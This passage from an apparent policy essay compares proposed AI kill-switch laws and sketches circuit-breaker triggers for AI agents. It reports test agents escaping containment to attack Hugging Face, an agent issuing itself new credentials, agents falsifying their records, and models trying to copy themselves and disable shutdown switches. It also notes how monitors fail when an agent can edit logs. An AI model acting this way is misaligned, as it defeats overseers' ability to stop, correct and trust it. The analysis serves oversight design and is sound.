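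But the attack on Hugging Face resulted from a test. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, and both the bill's supporters and the press have treated the attack as the reason for it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not cover the attack, because of the exclusion and because OpenAI had not released the model involved. The exclusion may leave out the attack because of when it was written. The draft is dated 13 July, when neither company knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, so whoever wrote the exclusion could not have had the incident in mind.

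A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI's lawyers would answer that the models were still in "other structured testing", a term the bill does not define. They would also argue that the bill applies only if the company offers the technology to others, which OpenAI did not do with the research model. This second argument looks hard to overcome if the order covers only that model.

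The UK AI Security Institute's incident also happened in a test. If the bill had been US law and applied to both organisations, the two best-documented AI attacks of the summer would have led to arguments about its definitions. Legislators could fix much of this by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a tested system affects anyone who has not agreed to take part. They would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally.

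### Who would have to obey

The bill would bind AI companies but not the electric utility, telecommunications carrier or hospital that officials might want to isolate. A utility that uses an AI agent could not receive an order because it does not earn $500 million by selling access to the agent.

If the agent's supplier were large enough, the Secretary could order it to suspend the utility's account that night. That would be an improvement, because no federal official now has clear power to do this quickly. The cloud company might also qualify if it ran the model and sold enough access to it. But the Secretary could not order the utility to freeze the altered schedules or close its links to its neighbours.

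The bill would also do little about copies outside the supplier's control. It covers technology offered through a hosted service or "other similar mechanism", wording that does not clearly fit a file anyone can download. The Secretary could take downloadable models into account when updating the definitions, but an order to the original developer would not stop copies held by others.

### Other proposals in Washington, California and London

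Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would leave the decision to use it with the companies. On 16 September Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. One senator's objection is little evidence of how a vote would go, but the day before, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of the AI bills to move.

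Kennedy's approach avoids giving the government a new power, but it depends on companies using their switches. In June, Anthropic used its switch only after receiving a binding letter. Under Kennedy's bill, officials in the same position would have to rely on persuasion or export law again.

California has moved further towards a government power to shut models down, although the executive order Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September did not create one. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), the order asked experts to recommend within two months how the state might require a kill switch for the most advanced models and have an independent organisation verify regularly that the switch works. It also asked for a definition of safety incidents that includes loss of control "such as the Hugging Face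 attack", which the federal bill may miss.

The recommendations Newsom released in mid-November include letting state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The state legislature would have to turn them into law, and Newsom leaves office in January. Regular verification may be the most useful recommendation. Lieu's bill, by contrast, would require a federal official to check a shutdown only after ordering one, so officials might not discover that it doesn't work until they need it.

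Congress could also limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of advanced AI, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include emergency shutdown, but officials would find it hard to use a shutdown power without incident reports. In November one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast reported that no revised text had followed.

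In Britain, a proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister order data centres to shut down. Because the power applies to buildings, it would cover AI from any developer, including the small firms and downloaded models that Lieu's bill would miss. But a shared data centre may also host a hospital's records or a bank's payments, and a shutdown would cut those off too. The minister would also have to know which building the AI was in. An order to the data centre's operator would cover its backup generators, which could keep the site running if the electricity company were ordered to cut the supply.

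| Proposal | Who could order a shutdown | Who would have to act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Large AI companies | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | No official; the company decides | Sellers of advanced models | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate |
| California recommendations | State officials | Companies running AI systems that officials consider dangerous | Needs legislation |
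| UK amendment | A minister | Data centres | Proposed |

The sponsors of these proposals want to stop the AI, and they have left the services that depend on it under older laws. None of the proposals would give anyone a new power to isolate a utility or a hospital group.

### Arguments for and against a standing power

Lieu calls the bill a "common sense idea" and argues that the country should not have to invent a procedure during a disaster. Supporters also argue that the power would help the industry, because people will use a powerful technology more readily if someone can stop it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) includes the line "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". Newsom argues that Washington has left a gap, since no federal law requires companies even to report a dangerous incident.

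Public concern about AI lends support to proposed shutdown laws. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. The article itself is more cautious, warning that lawmakers have not settled who would activate a shutdown switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified.

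Security engineers worry that an attacker could use any kill switch. Someone who broke into a leading AI company's shutdown system, or sent the company a convincing forged order, could disable thousands of businesses at once. Supporters can answer that the switch already exists. Anthropic shut off two models for all their users in an evening, and any company that hosts a model can do the same. Lieu's bill would require a company to keep that ability without connecting the government to it, so an attacker would still have to deceive the company's staff. A forged order is the more realistic danger. The federal office that handles mobile-phone shutdowns first checks that a request is genuine. The department would need a similar check, with contact details agreed beforehand so that it takes minutes.

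Political abuse is a harder problem. An order needs a covered incident and a court can review it, so Charles (2026) overstates the risk in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, which warns that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". But the loss-of-control clause is so broad that a hostile official could probably find a qualifying incident at almost any large AI company. Under the bill, public-records laws would not cover the information companies submit, and the Secretary would not have to publish reasons for an order. After the dispute over whether politics influenced the June order, critics would have grounds for suspicion. Making orders expire after a few days and requiring the Secretary to publish the reasons afterwards would answer much of this objection without delaying orders.

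A shutdown would also hurt people who depend on the AI. When Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* also raises concerns about business continuity. Lieu's bill would have the department consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version or a backup system. These measures would help less at a hospital that has no backup and whose staff have stopped practising the manual method. The bill directs the department to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but doesn't expressly require the Secretary to do so when signing an order.

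Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the separate problem that a capable model may resist shutdown. It reports that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. Lieu's bill treats such resistance as grounds for an order, but the order would go to the company whose switch had just failed. Officials would then need power over the data centre or the network, as in the British amendment.

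### How stock exchanges decide in advance

A standing power shortens the legal work, but people still have to meet, consult and decide. Stock exchanges avoid that delay by agreeing months or years beforehand when trading will stop. US regulators and exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by almost 23% in a day. The current rules compare the S&P 500, an index of large companies, with its closing level the day before:

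- A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes.
- A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes.
- A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

The two shorter halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m. onward, when little of the trading day is left. The 7% breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, and trading resumed after 15 minutes each time. Nobody had to decide whether each fall was justified or who had caused it.

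China's stock market circuit breaker shows how a badly chosen threshold can make a fall worse. On 4 January 2016, the country's stock exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt when the market fell 5% and closure for the day when it fell 7%. Both were triggered that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the system. One common explanation is that traders who saw the limit approaching hurried to sell before trading stopped. The limits were also close together, so the market had little room to recover after the first halt.

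The American circuit breakers work partly because everyone accepts the measurement. The index is public, updates constantly and is very hard for one trader to move by 7%. The halt is also short, so a mistaken one does limited damage. An automatic trigger for AI would need the same qualities, and most of the obvious candidates lack at least one. For example, an agent's actions are easy to count, but a busy agent doing its job may take as many as one attacking somebody.

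### What could trip a breaker for AI

OpenAI has said it aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe issues. This would save the half-hour its monitoring staff now have to check an alert, and sometimes much more. On 27 June, the day of the first alert, an automatic system would have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, but only if someone had already classified that kind of alert as severe. People who considered the activity normal for a hacking test might have made the same mistake when setting the threshold.

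The best triggers are probably simple facts about what an agent may never do, measured by equipment it can't alter.

| Trigger | Where it might have helped | Harmless causes |
|---|---|---|
| An account acts after engineers revoke its credentials | The utility's maintenance agent | A session that takes a few minutes to close |
| A sealed test environment contacts the internet | OpenAI's tests | A software update that staff forgot to block |
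| Equipment settings change without a matching human approval | The maintenance agent, before anyone noticed | An urgent repair with late paperwork |
| The agent's record disagrees with an independent one | The falsified records in OpenAI's tests | Clock errors or missing data |

None of these would have worked in every case. In the UK institute's test, the agents had permission to use the internet, so connecting to it was not evidence that anything was wrong. Stopping the runs automatically at the first alert would have saved less than an hour, because the alert came three days late.

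A permission that expires would remove the need for an alarm. The maintenance agent might receive access to the switching schedules for one hour at a time and lose it unless an engineer renewed it. If the engineers became suspicious or lost contact with the agent, they could let its access expire. This works only if the equipment enforces the expiry and the agent can't do what the agent in the Brown University case did and issue itself new credentials. It would also sometimes stop the agent unnecessarily, when an engineer forgot to renew access or the network failed.

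Requiring several measurements to agree is another way to reduce false alarms. Nuclear reactors commonly shut down automatically when, for instance, two out of three sensors pass a limit. Suppose a company installs three detectors, each as accurate as the one in the earlier calculation, that make their mistakes independently, and acts when at least two agree. If each detector wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless events, the share that at least two wrongly flag is

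3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³

With *f* at 1%, as before, that is about 0.03%. By the same formula, if each detector catches 99% of real failures, at least two will catch a given failure 99.97% of the time. If one event in 1,000 is a real failure, the chance that an alarm is real rises from 9% to about 77%.

The improvement depends on the detectors failing independently. Three programs that read the same log count as one detector if the agent can edit that log. A better combination for the utility would be the equipment's access records, power-flow measurements from a neighbouring utility, and the list of changes a human supervisor had approved.

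Even at 77% precision, nearly one automatic shutdown in four would be a mistake. That error rate is acceptable if the breaker suspends one agent and engineers take over its work, but it would be much harder to accept if the breaker disconnected a region's hospitals from their networks. Nobody has found a sign of sector-wide AI failure that is as reliable as low frequency is for the grid.

An AI circuit breaker should also reset differently from a stock market's. A stock market reopens after 15 minutes because a pause gives traders time to think. A faulty agent will still have the fault after 15 minutes, as OpenAI's agents did when the company restarted its tests in July. A person should therefore have to approve the restart, and whoever wants the agent running again should have to show that it is safe.

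### Who answers for a false alarm

If a breaker trips for no good reason and a hospital loses its scheduling system for a morning, there could be a dispute over who pays for the damage. Traders can rarely recover money they lose in a market halt, because the exchanges are following approved rules and limit claims against themselves in their terms. AI companies and utilities have no similar arrangement. The Federal Power Act protects companies that obey an order, but an automatic trip happens without one. The utility, the software supplier and the company that built the breaker would probably each blame the others under their contracts.

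Liability rules would affect how well the breaker works. A company that had to pay for every false trip but could expect to escape blame for a missed failure would set the threshold so high that the breaker almost never tripped. A company protected from liability in both cases would have little reason to keep the sensors accurate.

A regulator could deal with both problems by approving the threshold in advance. A company that installed the approved breaker and maintained it properly would not have to pay for an honest false alarm, but one that neglected the sensors or changed the setting would. The regulator would then share the blame for a bad threshold, so officials would have a reason to demand tests before approving it. They could start with breakers that suspend a single agent, where a mistake means a few hours of manual work, and record how often those trip for no reason.
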